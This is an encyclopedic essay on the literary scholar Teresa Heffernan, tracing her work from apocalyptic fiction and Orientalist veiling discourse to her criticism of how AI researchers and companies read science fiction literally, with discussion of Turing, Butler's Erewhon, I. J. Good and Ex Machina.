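# Teresa Heffernan: from the study of apocalyptic fiction to criticism of the AI industry's use of stories

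## Education, the post at Saint Mary's University and the earlier books

Teresa Heffernan is Professor of English Language and Literature at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and a critic of the way the AI industry uses stories. Heffernan uses "AI industry" to mean the companies, funders and researchers who develop and promote artificial intelligence. The University of Toronto's *Visiting Public Humanities Faculty Fellow* describes a fellowship project in which Heffernan argues that this industry has long marketed the idea that nothing separates humans from machines, through "overly literal readings of fictions". Reading a story literally here means treating it as a forecast or a plan instead of interpreting its irony, figurative language and satire. For example, someone might watch a film about a robot child and conclude that engineers will soon build one. People who read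 this way accept fiction in place of evidence and overlook the social and environmental harm that the real machines cause.

The argument bears on predictions of superintelligence (a machine far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task) and warnings of existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). It also bears on the hopes of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits.

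Heffernan sees an old quarrel behind all this. *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction* begins with the English satirist Thomas Love Peacock, who wrote in 1820, as science gained authority and industry changed the English countryside, that poetry had become useless. He called the poet "a semi-barbarian in a civilized community". A professor of English who comments on robots can expect to be dismissed in a similar way. Heffernan's reply draws on two decades of work about novels, nations and veils, most of which is not about machines.

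### Degrees, appointment and teaching

Saint Mary's University's academic calendar for 2000–2001 (Saint Mary's University, 1999) lists Heffernan as an assistant professor of English with a B.A. and an M.A. from Ottawa and a Ph.D. from Toronto. The university's graduate calendar for 2013–2014 gives the same degrees and lists her as a professor. The public record does not include the dates of her degrees or the title of her doctoral dissertation, and it has little information about her appointment. The best evidence of when she started is the programme for a staff ceremony in November 2023, *29th Annual Employee Recognition Awards* (Saint Mary's University, 2023), which lists her among employees with 25 years of service. This suggests that she started around 1998.

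Heffernan teaches courses in literary theory, feminist theory, the novel and critical posthumanism, according to the profile *Teresa Heffernan* on the Saint Mary's University site. Critical posthumanism sounds like transhumanism but is close to its opposite. Critical posthumanists doubt that "the human" was ever self-contained and superior, and they pay attention to bodies, animals and environments. Transhumanists mostly keep the old idea of the sovereign human mind and want to house it in a better body or machine.

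Heffernan was publishing well before the Halifax post. Canadian Literature's *Teresa Heffernan* (2015) records a 1992 article on *The Biggest Modern Woman of the World*, Susan Swan's novel about a nineteenth-century Nova Scotian giantess who worked for the showman P. T. Barnum. The article is subtitled "Constructing the Female Subject", and Heffernan later devoted a book to how other people look at and describe a woman's body. Between 1998 and 2001, Heffernan published articles on mourning in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's letters from Turkey, and apocalypse and the nation in Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*. Heffernan returned to these subjects over the next fifteen years, discussing Morrison and Rushdie in the first monograph and Montagu in the second.

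### *Post-Apocalyptic Culture*

In everyday English an apocalypse is a catastrophe, but the Greek word *apokalypsis* means an uncovering. In the Book of Revelation, the destruction of the world matters because it reveals what history was for, and a better world follows. Heffernan (2008) keeps this older sense in *Post-Apocalyptic Culture* and stresses that it had secular versions as well as religious ones. For example, a revolutionary who expects the last crisis of capitalism to show the true direction of history has an apocalyptic belief.

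Heffernan uses "post-apocalyptic" to describe a culture that no longer believes the end will reveal a meaning, which has little to do with ruined cities. By this test, a film in which survivors of a plague found a purer society is apocalyptic, while a novel in which nobody dies could be post-apocalyptic if its characters wait for a conclusion that would make sense of their lives and none arrives. She argues that twentieth-century fiction shows this belief weakening, first among the modernists and then further among the postmodernists.

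The book has four parts, on the End, History, Nation and Man, with two chapters in each. Judging by the chapter titles and the order in which the publisher lists the eight novelists Heffernan discusses, each part appears to pair a modernist with a later writer: William Faulkner with Don DeLillo on the End, Ford Madox Ford with Morrison on History, E. M. Forster with Rushdie on Nation, and D. H. Lawrence with Angela Carter on Man. Modern Europeans expected history, nation and man to reach completion. History would reach a destination, a people would fulfil its potential, and a new man would replace the old one. The last chapter, presumably on Carter, is about the new woman.

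The thesis's approach to individual books is easiest to see with *Midnight's Children*. National independence is an apocalyptic event in the full sense of the word, because an old order ends at a stated hour and a people is revealed as what it always was. Rushdie sets up such a revelation with comic exactness. The narrator, Saleem Sinai, is born at the stroke of midnight on 15 August 1947, the moment of India's independence, and the prime minister writes to tell the baby that his life will mirror the nation's. A thousand other children born in that hour have magical gifts, and Saleem can bring them together by telepathy.

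Rushdie then undermines it. A midwife has swapped Saleem with another baby, so the child of the nation's destiny is the wrong child. The magical children quarrel along the lines of class, religion and region that divide their parents. During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, the government hunts down the children and has them sterilised. At the end Saleem expects to crumble into as many specks of dust as India has people. He has preserved his story in pickle jars, one for each chapter, and he leaves the last jar empty. The ending brings destruction but reveals nothing, which illustrates what Heffernan means by the post-apocalyptic condition.

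Heffernan also asks what the political consequences are for a society that does without revelation as an organising principle. People who believe they know where history is heading can justify sacrificing anyone who gets in the way, as the Emergency government in Rushdie's novel does with children who embody too many possible Indias. Giving up the promised end removes that excuse, but it also removes a good deal of hope, since movements for emancipation have also relied on the belief that the present order will fall and something truer will come to light.

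The eight novelists are good evidence about ambitious literary fiction in English but weaker evidence about "culture", the broader word in the title. Many readers in the same period never lost faith in the end. The *Left Behind* novels, in which the prophecies of Revelation come true in the present-day United States, began to appear in 1995 and sold tens of millions of copies. Heffernan evidently saw the difficulty, since she titled the conclusion "The Return of End Times". The thesis is safest as a claim about one literary tradition and the intellectual world around it.

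Heffernan uses novels as evidence here, and later criticizes the AI industry for using fiction as evidence. The two positions are compatible only because the fiction is used as evidence of different things. A reader can learn a great deal from *Midnight's Children* about what people hoped for from independence and how those hopes soured, but nothing about whether telepathy works. On Heffernan's view, people who cite films to show what machines are about to do make the same mistake as a reader who treats the novel as evidence about telepathy.

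The review excerpts that the publisher uses to advertise the book are mildly favorable. Ivan Stacy, in the *Modern Language Review*, called Heffernan's study "a useful starting point" for examining twenty-first-century fiction, and Jesse Wolfe, in *Kritikon Litterarum*, recommended it to students of apocalypticism and of twentieth-century fiction. Both excerpts are single sentences chosen to sell the book, so they are little guide to what either reviewer disliked.

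Five years later, Jessica Hurley (2013) raised an objection in *Still Writing Backwards*, published in the literary journal *FRAME*. She complains that critics have treated "postmodern" and "post-apocalyptic" as the same thing with almost no argument. The habit goes back to Fredric Jameson, the Marxist critic who defined postmodernism by a sense that things such as ideology, art and social class had already ended. James Berger, whose 1999 book *After the End* is a standard work on the subject, added that the decisive catastrophe seems to have already happened, so that daily disasters are only "a complex form of stasis". In a footnote, Hurley names Heffernan and Elizabeth Rosen as following Berger in the "easy transition" from one term to the other.

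Hurley sees the harm as coming in two steps. If the end has already happened, nothing further can change, so political action is pointless. And to say when it happened, critics list real horrors, such as the Holocaust, or Hiroshima, or American slavery, as if they were interchangeable. Hurley draws here on the historian Dominick LaCapra, who separates *loss*, which befalls particular people at a particular time, from *absence*, the lack of some absolute that nobody ever had. Treating loss as absence reduces the dead of a particular atrocity to part of a general mood. Hurley prefers the approach of Daniel Grausam, who explains the postmodern trouble with endings by the single historical fact that after 1945 the world might end at any time.

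Hurley's criticism applies to Heffernan only in part. The longer argument quotes Berger and is about the field, and Heffernan appears only in the footnote. Berger's thesis concerns a catastrophe that has supposedly taken place, whereas Heffernan's concerns the expectation that an end will mean something, which can fade without any catastrophe. Heffernan is also not obviously careless of particular losses. Her 1998 article approached *Beloved*, a novel about a woman who killed her daughter to keep her out of slavery, as a problem of mourning, which is a response to loss. Still, the book's framing encourages the slide that Hurley describes. It uses *Beloved* as one example of a century's waning faith in history, so slavery is at some risk of becoming an illustration of that decline.

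The underlying disagreement is about what to do with apocalypse. Hurley's own example is *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, Walter Miller's 1959 novel, in which monks preserve scraps of science after a nuclear war and, over some eighteen centuries, help make a second one possible. Critics have usually taken it as proof that humanity is doomed to repeat itself. Hurley points out that Miller opens with a conditional (a monk "might never have discovered" the fatal documents but for a chance meeting), which implies from the first sentence that events could have gone differently. Hurley suggests that the end of everything may be only the end of everything we can imagine, and a place to begin again. This is close to the old sense of apocalypse, an ending that leads to something better. Heffernan had described a culture that could no longer believe in such an ending, and Hurley would like to recover some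 of that belief.

### *Veiled Figures*

*Apokalypsis* means "unveiling", so veils were perhaps a natural subject for a scholar of apocalypse. One chapter of the 2008 book, probably the one on Rushdie judging by its position, is already titled "Unveiling Nations". The second monograph's other source is Montagu, who went to the Ottoman Empire in 1716 as the wife of the British ambassador and described it in letters published in 1763, after her death.

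In the most famous of them, Montagu visits a women's bathhouse in Sofia, where she is the only person dressed. The bathers urge her to undress. She opens her dress far enough to show her stays, and they conclude that her husband has locked her into the contraption. The scene upsets the usual arrangement, in which a free European looks at a confined Eastern woman. Elsewhere Montagu remarks that the veil lets Ottoman women go out unrecognised and so gives them more liberty than English ladies have.

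"Feminism against the East/West Divide", Heffernan's article on the letters, appeared in *Eighteenth-Century Studies* in 2000, and its title already contains most of the later thesis. In 2003 Heffernan and the literary scholar Jill Didur wrote "Revisiting the Subaltern in the New Empire" for *Cultural Studies*. Postcolonial critics use "subaltern" for people whom the powerful leave without a political voice. In 2012, according to Saint Mary's University, Heffernan and Daniel O'Quinn, a scholar of the eighteenth century, published an edition of *The Turkish Embassy Letters* with Broadview Press. Heffernan had been working on Montagu for at least sixteen years when the monograph appeared, and the book mainly adds range by extending a question about one traveller to the present.

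In *Veiled Figures*, Heffernan (2016) starts from the disputes over Islam and the veil that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and observes that the West has been fascinated with veiling for more than three centuries. The subtitle includes the phrase "the Spectres of Orientalism". Orientalism is the critic Edward Said's 1978 term for the Western habit of describing "the East" as the West's opposite and inferior. Heffernan argues that talk of veiling and unveiling sustains the supposed clash of civilizations, and that each age has used women's bodies to mark the line between them.

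In Heffernan's account, the dividing line shifts over time. In the eighteenth century it ran between religion and reason, and a veiled woman could stand for superstition and lifting the veil for enlightenment. In the nineteenth it ran between the *umma*, the community of Muslim believers wherever they live, and the Western nation, with its territory and citizens. These were rival ideas of whom a person belongs with, and a woman's dress could be taken as a sign of loyalty to one or the other. In the contemporary period the line runs between global capitalism and Islamism, the politics that would order the state by Islamic law. Laura Bush's radio address of November 2001, which tied the war in Afghanistan to the rights of Afghan women, is a familiar example of the rhetoric.

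Across the three periods, the opponents in the quarrel over the veil change every century or so, while the veiled woman stays in the middle. This makes it likely that the veil's meaning has also changed and that the argument is seldom about her.

Heffernan contrasts this rhetoric with travel narratives, harem literature and other writing, much of it by women who had seen both East and West. They include Montagu; Anna Bowman Dodd, an American journalist; Demetra Vaka Brown, who grew up Greek in Constantinople and emigrated to the United States; and Zeyneb Hanoum, an Ottoman woman who fled to Europe. In Heffernan's reading, such writers "complicate and interrupt these divides". When Zeyneb Hanoum visited the House of Commons, for example, she found the women spectators seated behind a lattice and asked her English friend why nobody had told her that the Ladies' Gallery was a harem. The scene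 reverses the roles in Montagu's bathhouse, and both scenes undermine the contrast between a free West and a captive East.

These women's accounts may not apply widely. Montagu got into Ottoman households because of her rank, and Zeyneb Hanoum's impressions reached English readers through an English editor, Grace Ellison. Such privileged and unusual women can upset a stereotype, but they are less able to report how most veiled women lived, and a reader who wants to know that would need social history. A few women who don't fit the rhetoric are enough for Heffernan's claim, because it is about the rhetoric itself.

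The comments that booksellers print with the book are positive. Roberta Micallef, in *Tulsa Studies in Women's Literature*, found its argument "original and well-documented". Georgia Carter, in the *Journal of Religion and Culture*, valued it as a hopeful alternative to the common narrative about the veil, and the historian Virginia Aksan, in an endorsement, praised its judicious handling of many women's voices. Carolyn McCue Gofman, in the *University of Toronto Quarterly*, places the book in the discussion that Said began and credits Heffernan with following him across disciplinary boundaries and with listening to "voices of compliance and resistance" alike.

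## From apocalyptic fiction to robotics: grants, laboratory visits and collaborators

Heffernan reports becoming interested in AI in 2010. In a 2022 Saint Mary's University profile, Heffernan recalls looking through scientific journals and noticing that people "kept referencing fiction like it was prophetic". Heffernan said this missed the whole point of fiction, which is that it doesn't come true.

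Heffernan later collected some examples in the essay that begins with Peacock. Amit Singhal, a former vice-president of Google, wrote that the *Star Trek* computer of his dreams was becoming a reality. Cynthia Breazeal, who directed a group at MIT that builds social robots (machines designed to keep people company), was inspired by the droids in *Star Wars* and concluded that such robots were about to enter our homes. Both went from being inspired by a story to claiming that it was coming true. Neither remark is sinister, and plenty of engineers chose their work because of something they saw as children.

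Heffernan's publications suggest that she had been moving toward this subject for some time before 2010. "Bovine Anxieties, Virgin Births, and the Secret of Life" appeared in 2003 in an issue of the journal *Cultural Critique* on posthumanism. Judging by its title, the article is about biotechnology, including cattle and reproduction without sex. Francis Crick supposedly announced in a Cambridge pub in 1953 that he had found "the secret of life", after he and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA. So Heffernan was already writing about scientists who hope to master life, and the stories that surround them, seven years before she noticed the same pattern in AI.

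The title of the 2015 article, "The Post-Apocalyptic Imaginary: Science, Fiction, and the Death Drive", repeats the key word of the 2008 book and adds "science". Freud conjectured that living things have an urge to return to an inorganic state, which he called the death drive. The term would suit people who hope to replace their bodies with hardware, though the title alone doesn't show that Heffernan used it that way. The 2010 date is probably right for her specific observation about AI, but her interest in science probably began earlier.

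Heffernan's work on robotics draws a good deal on her earlier books. *Post-Apocalyptic Culture* described people who had stopped expecting the end to reveal anything, but many in the AI industry still expect it to. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with their machines around 2045 and leave biology behind, which is an apocalypse in the old sense. Like the readers of *Left Behind*, he does not fit easily into the account in *Post-Apocalyptic Culture*. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on robotics, Heffernan (2019) cites Kurzweil's book and a novel by DeLillo, one of the writers in the 2008 study.

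Heffernan's robotics research also uses a method from her earlier work. *Veiled Figures* contrasts political rhetoric about veiled women with what women travellers wrote, and the robotics research contrasts the AI industry's rhetoric with the fiction it borrows. Unlike her earlier work, the robotics research involves collaboration with working scientists, attention to waste, water and data, and laboratory visits to see the machines.

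### The SSHRC project and the laboratories

The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), Canada's federal funder of humanities research, paid for a project called "Where Science Meets Fiction: Social Robots and the Ethical Imagination". The organisers of a 2017 workshop wrote in their report, *Cyborg Futures*, that the project aimed to shift a conversation about robots that fiction had animated but the military and industry dominated. The report doesn't give the grant's size or dates, but the project was under way by March 2017, and in 2022 the university still described Heffernan's recent work as SSHRC research. The report survives as a repost by the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. The foundation's advisers include many transhumanists, so the project had at least some readers among the people it criticises.

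Heffernan also visited what Saint Mary's University calls some of the top robotics labs in Japan and the United States, and talked to leaders and specialists there. The university doesn't name the labs or the people. Recursor.tv's *Cyborg Futures*, an interview published just before the workshop, gives some idea of Heffernan's interests. It has a photograph of Heffernan with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid sold by the Japanese company SoftBank, and also covers RoBoHon, a small robot that Sharp sells in Japan as a mobile phone. RoBoHon has big eyes and a high voice, and it dances. Its owner pays for the machine, a large data plan and insurance, while the robot collects information about the owner that makes companies richer. On this view, the robot's charm is part of the business model, because people will let a cute companion record things they would hide from a salesman.

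In the same interview, Heffernan asked what happens when the companion breaks or a new model comes out, and whether you just put the old one out on the curb. Breazeal's home robot, Jibo, soon became an example. It reached customers in 2017, the company wound down in 2018, and in 2019 Jibo robots played a message telling their owners that their servers would shut off. Some owners were upset, which shows that the attachment was real on the owners' side.

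The visits left Heffernan doubtful about the field's vocabulary. Heffernan told the university that when people in robotics talk about machines becoming more human or more intelligent, they mean more storage, more data, faster computing and better algorithms, and that this "has little to do with human intelligence". This is a fair description of what goes into the machines, but it doesn't settle what they can do. A list of what goes into a brain, such as glucose, salts and protein, wouldn't sound much like intelligence either. Heffernan's objection is stronger against calling machines "human" than against calling them "intelligent".

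Heffernan would rather talk about environmental effects, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and water use. The profile cites the Water Resources Center at Texas Tech University for the claim that a typical data centre uses 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a city of about 50,000 people. It is doubtful that this is typical, because Google reported that its data centres, which are large, averaged about 450,000 gallons a day in 2021. Heffernan's broader comparison holds up better. People call data the new oil because it is lucrative, and she replies that it also resembles the automobile in needing a vast, resource-intensive infrastructure that buyers don't see.

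### The Cyborg Futures workshop

The workshop, held at Saint Mary's on 31 March and 1 April 2017, was free, open to the public and livestreamed. Speakers came from literary theory, digital culture, anthropology, sociology, environmental studies, robotics and evolutionary biology. Heffernan told Recursor.tv why four of them were there.

Vikram Chandra, a novelist who has worked as a programmer, could speak about the difference between writing a story and writing code. His talk was called "The Pleasures of Ambiguity", and a novelist may spend years adding the kind of ambiguity that a programmer has to remove before a program will run. The biologist John Long has built swimming robots modelled on early vertebrates and bred them over successive generations to test ideas about how backbones evolved. Heffernan invited him to explain how evolution differs from what people in the tech industry say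 about it. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh writes short fictional scenarios based on the state of the science, and he worries about the concentration of capital in a few companies.

Louis Chude-Sokei came to speak about race and technology. In *The Sound of Culture* he discusses Joice Heth, an elderly enslaved woman whom P. T. Barnum exhibited in 1835 as George Washington's nurse. When ticket sales fell, Barnum spread a rumour that Heth was really an automaton, and crowds came back to check. Engineers who treat the question of whether something that looks human is a machine as purely technical tend not to know that white audiences have asked it about Black people.

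Heffernan had two further subjects in mind. The first was robot rights, which Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) presents through allusions to slavery and the Holocaust. People often compare rights for robots with rights for animals. Heffernan objects that animal species are vanishing while robots multiply, and that humans depend on animals. A defender of robot rights could accept this and care about both. Her objection is stronger as a complaint about how people divide their attention between the two.

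The second was immortality, and her argument here is weaker. Heffernan told the interviewer that literature has promised immortality since *Gilgamesh*, and that people today don't live to very different ages from the ancient Greeks. But Gilgamesh fails to become immortal, because a snake eats the plant that restores youth while he is bathing. Some ancient Greeks did reach eighty, so the maximum age has risen less than the average. But historians usually put life expectancy at birth in antiquity between twenty and thirty-five years, and the world figure is now above seventy. Most of that gain came from clean water, vaccines and better food. Pointing this out would have been a better reply to the transhumanists than denying the gain.

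### The 2019 volume

Heffernan (2019), in *Cyborg Futures*, brought together contributors from the same seven fields for Palgrave Macmillan. The book has nine chapters in under 200 pages. Long wrote "Evolution Ain't Engineering", Chude-Sokei wrote "Race and Robotics", and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who spent years studying how people use machines at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote "Demystifying the Intelligent Machine". Other chapters in *Cyborg Futures* take up existential risk, the business of ethics and Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*

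The book's chapter on war goes far beyond literary criticism. In *Visions of swarming robots*, Crogan (2019) examines reports by American think tanks and the US Air Force that argue for robotic swarms, groups of machines that coordinate with one another as bees or starlings do. One of the main reports is *The Coming Swarm*, which Paul Scharre wrote in 2014 for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. Scharre recommends that people supervise the mission instead of directly controlling each machine, and that the machines manoeuvre and carry out tasks by themselves.

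Crogan bases the criticism on the work of the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who builds on Aristotle. Aristotle ranked living things by the kind of soul they have. Plants grow and reproduce, animals also perceive and move, and humans also reason. But Stiegler holds that humans reason only now and then. Most of the time they act from habit and reflex, and they follow their own culture just as automatically. The culture stays worth following because someone can occasionally stop and ask whether a habit is still right.

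A swarm perceives and reacts, like Aristotle's animals, but does not reflect. An army that gives a swarm the job of killing therefore removes reflection from the killing. Crogan also rejects the excuse that violence is just the animal in us. Thinking beings use tools to carry out both drone strikes from another continent and massacres with knives, and they are answerable for both. The "stupidity" in the chapter's title seems to be that of clever people in well-funded institutes who use their powers of reflection to plan a war that needs less reflection.

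Scharre could answer that the commander still reflects before sending the swarm. Armies already work this way with mines and homing torpedoes, which kill some time after the decision to use them. Whether that is enough depends on how much can change between the order and the attack. If a family drives into the area after the order, someone has to be in a position to notice. Crogan explains well why this gap matters, but the Stieglerian framework doesn't give a lawyer or a general a way to judge how long a gap is too long.

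This chapter is in mild tension with its editor's views. Stiegler holds that humans have been part technical since the first flint tools, so biology and technology can't be neatly separated. Heffernan insists on the difference between a living thing and a machine. I think both can be right, because the fact that humans have always needed tools doesn't mean that a tool can become a living thing.

### Heffernan's chapter on *Ex Machina*

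Heffernan's own chapter is "Fiction Meets Science: Ex Machina, Artificial Intelligence and the Robotics Industry". In a note in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), she says it is about the problems of reading fiction literally and the influence of such readings on science. In the same note, she credits Isabella Hermann, a writer on science fiction, with a related warning that science communicators who borrow stock science-fiction images can mislead people about AI.

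In Alex Garland's 2015 film Ex Machina, a young programmer, Caleb, wins a week at the remote house of Nathan, who owns the search-engine company where he works. Nathan has built a robot, Ava, and wants Caleb to judge whether she is conscious. The judge in Alan Turing's well-known test can't see whether the other party is a machine, but Caleb can see Ava's wiring, and Nathan wants to know if he will still believe she is conscious. He does, and he helps her escape. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb locked inside the house.

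In a 2017 interview with Recursor.tv, Heffernan criticises how Ex Machina presents evolution. Film-makers invite scientists to help them get the science right, and Garland consulted an AI researcher, Murray Shanahan. Yet the film shows evolution as a line from humans to AI, most plainly when Nathan predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossil skeletons in Africa. Heffernan says evolutionary biologists would call this linear view religion, because evolution looks much more like a tree or a web.

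Evolution branches like a tree, so no species is the next step up from another. Chimpanzees are our cousins and are not on their way to becoming human, and extinction does not move a species to a higher stage. If people picture evolution as a ladder instead, a machine that can outthink us seems the obvious candidate for the rung above ours, and its arrival looks like a natural event for which nobody is responsible. Viewers who call Ava the next stage of evolution overlook the company behind her. She has no parents and belongs to no population, so she did not evolve in any ordinary sense. One man designed her, scrapped the earlier versions and trained her on data he took from the users of his search engine and from the world's phones.

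This is a good argument against a way of talking about AI, but it is less clear that it works against the film. The line about fossils is spoken by Nathan, a vain drunk, and Heffernan should consider that it may be ironic, as she asks other readers to do. Garland even jokes about bad reading when Caleb says that making a conscious machine would belong to the history of gods and Nathan later misquotes him as having called Nathan a god. But Ava wins, and the last scenes show her among people on a city street, so the plot partly proves Nathan right. The film supports either reading, which fits Heffernan's general view that fiction needs interpreting but makes *Ex Machina* a less clear example of the problem than the interview implies.

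### The book series and the fellowships

*Cyborg Futures* appeared in Palgrave's series Social and Cultural Studies of Robots and AI, which Heffernan edits with the anthropologists Kathleen Richardson and Cathrine Hasse. Richardson, of De Montfort University in Leicester, started the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. Hasse, of Aarhus University, led a European project that studied how robot designers think about the people their machines will affect. Heffernan wrote the essay on Peacock as a statement for the series. In it she complains about Singularity University, the Silicon Valley company that Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded to teach people to solve humanity's "grand challenges" with technology. The company offered no courses in history, literature or philosophy. She also concedes that machine learning and robotics "have lots to offer". Peacock had compared the poet's mind to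 a crab walking backward, and she ends the essay by pointing out that crabs walk sideways.

Heffernan also runs a website, Social Robot Futures, which hosts material from the workshop, including Chandra's talk. Three visiting posts followed the book, according to the biographical note in *Mecha is not Orga*, an announcement of a lecture at St. Francis Xavier University in Nova Scotia. In 2019–20 Heffernan was a visiting professor at the AI Lab of the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics. *The Dangers of Mystifying Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a three-page article published in the *Toronto Journal of Theology* in 2020, returns to the concern with religious language. Heffernan argues there that myth and magic have surrounded AI from the start and distract people from the real threat, which is that large technology companies grow rich by privatising the material world and restructuring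 labour.

In autumn 2022 Heffernan went to Heidelberg University as a fellow of the Käte Hamburger Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies (CAPAS) to continue her work on the future of AI and how people might use it responsibly and sustainably. The centre's subject closely matched her earlier work on apocalyptic fiction, and its journal, *Apocalyptica*, published her 2023 paper on literal reading.

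The third post, in January 2024, was at the Jackman Humanities Institute in Toronto, whose theme that year was absence. Heffernan's project was called "'Intelligence' in the Absence of Life". According to Johnston's *JHI Circle of Fellows Spotlight* (2024), it starts with John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The workshop's founding conjecture was that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Heffernan says the conjecture soon became gospel, and that McCarthy later wished he had chosen the name "computational intelligence".

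Heffernan holds that a simulation of intelligence lacks something, however good its output looks, and that the missing thing is life. On this view, simulating intelligence is like simulating a storm, which produces no actual rain. But a simulated addition gives the right sum and is therefore an addition. If intelligence is like addition, a good enough simulation of it is real intelligence, whether or not anything is alive. Her argument therefore needs a reason why solving a problem requires a living body. It is easier to see why grief or hunger would require one than why chess would.

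At the time of the fellowship, Heffernan was writing a book, *Where AI Meets Fiction*. She has also continued the military side of the SSHRC project, contributing the chapter "Autonomous Weapons in Fiction and the Fiction of Autonomous Weapons" to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). It appears between a chapter on female-looking robot weapons in films since 1927 and a chapter on the stories that shape military AI in India.

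## The argument that AI researchers read fiction literally

Heffernan makes the full case in "Orga is not Mecha", a paper in the second issue of *Apocalyptica*. The issue is dated 2023, but Heffernan mentions an Oxford institute that closed in April 2024, so the text must have changed after that date. The title comes from Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, in which people call machines "mecha" and living beings "orga".

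In Heffernan's account, a satirical novel gave Alan Turing the idea that machines might seize control. His wartime colleague I. J. Good also appealed to science fiction, and transhumanists and rich donors later made the idea respectable. Heffernan sees no science behind it, and suggests that intelligent people believe it out of guilt about the damage that the AI industry does to society and the environment.

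Heffernan borrows the critic Frank Kermode's distinction between fiction and myth, which he defined as "a fiction not consciously held to be fictive". Novelists know they are making things up, and their readers can argue about what a story means, but that argument stops once people take the story for fact. Heffernan adds that since Plato's "noble lie", elites have often spread myths to keep their power, so she is accusing the AI industry of something more serious than misreading fiction.

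### Turing and *Erewhon*

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has given up machinery. One of its scholars had argued that machines evolve as animals do, only faster, and would end up ruling people. The Erewhonians then destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after arguing for years about the mangle, a hand-cranked device for pressing laundry, which they finally ruled to be dangerous.

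Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 radio talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as they do in the novel. Heffernan calls Turing "overly literal" and concludes that he missed the joke.

Butler meant the machine chapters of *Erewhon* (1872) as a joke. In the preface to the second edition, he denied laughing at Darwin and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He had already told Darwin in a letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had developed it "without a particle of serious meaning". He also named his target, *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which Heffernan doesn't mention. In that book, Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it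 with the natural world. For example, he thought that the way insects change form makes life after death easier to believe in. Samuel Butler was therefore mocking people who reason from resemblances, which suits Heffernan's case.

Butler returned to the subject, however, in an 1880 book quoted in Gonçalves's *Irony with a Point* (2023). He asked why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living, and went on to doubt that there was any firm line between living and non-living matter. His letter was also an apology to a man he revered, so he had a reason to play down whatever he half believed. Still, the literal reading that Heffernan complains about is common enough. In January 2025, Slashdot covered a newspaper letter that Butler wrote in 1863, an early version of the machine chapters, under the headline *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

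Gonçalves also disputes that Turing was a literal reader. He thinks Turing was himself a satirist, mocking intellectuals who prized their own cleverness. In the 1951 talk, Turing asks listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines are possible, and predicts opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". Heffernan's quotation begins after both remarks. But Gonçalves also holds that Turing believed in the machines, so Turing may have got Butler's joke and made the prediction anyway. In another talk that year, Turing spoke of a "new danger" and of keeping machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, so an essayist in The New York Review of Books goes too far the other way in writing that his imaginary machines "weren't the least bit menacing".

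Turing's reasoning doesn't depend on Butler's *Erewhon*. He says that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he infers that they would overtake us. He cites Butler only at the end, to illustrate the conclusion. Turing had compared machines to a rival species in a 1948 report without citing Butler. According to his mother, the novel "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine, so Heffernan may well be right about the inspiration. The argument is thin because Turing doesn't explain why machines that outthink us would want to control us or how they would manage it.

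### The "child machine"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) introduced his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. He suggested that the best way to build such a machine was to imitate a child's mind and then educate it. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as its heredity, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

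Heffernan examined this proposal in "The Imitation Game, the 'Child Machine,' and the Fathers of AI", published in *AI & Society* in 2022. Heffernan traces much of what is wrong with the field to Turing's paper, and argues that people in AI treat intelligence as computation, the brain as a mechanism, and programming as a substitute for having children, while ignoring the physical side of computers.

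Turing gave some support to the point about children, though he was teasing the clergy. He answered the objection that only God can create souls by writing that building thinking machines would usurp that power no more than "the procreation of children" does.

The point about the physical side is harder to apply to Turing. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he modelled his child machines on the human cortex, which uses little energy, and expected people to raise them like children. Gonçalves notes that a person, not a corporation, would own and teach each machine. The companies that now train AI on enormous collections of other people's writing have departed from this plan. Turing and Heffernan at least agree about robot children, since he hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would have "the unpleasant quality of artificial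 flowers".

In her conference paper *Mothers of AI?*, Heffernan defends Ada Lovelace against Turing. Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not "originate anything". Turing thought she had not considered what greater speed and storage would make possible. Heffernan replies that Lovelace, as a poet's daughter, more likely saw the limits of machines that follow rules. But her father, Byron, left England when she was a baby, and her mother had her taught mathematics partly to protect her from his influence, so her parentage is weak evidence for Heffernan's reading. It matters more whether Lovelace's limit applies to a machine that learns, since programmers write its learning procedure but not what it will learn.

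### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Heffernan quotes his claim that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Heffernan replies that people should take fiction seriously without taking its figures of speech literally.

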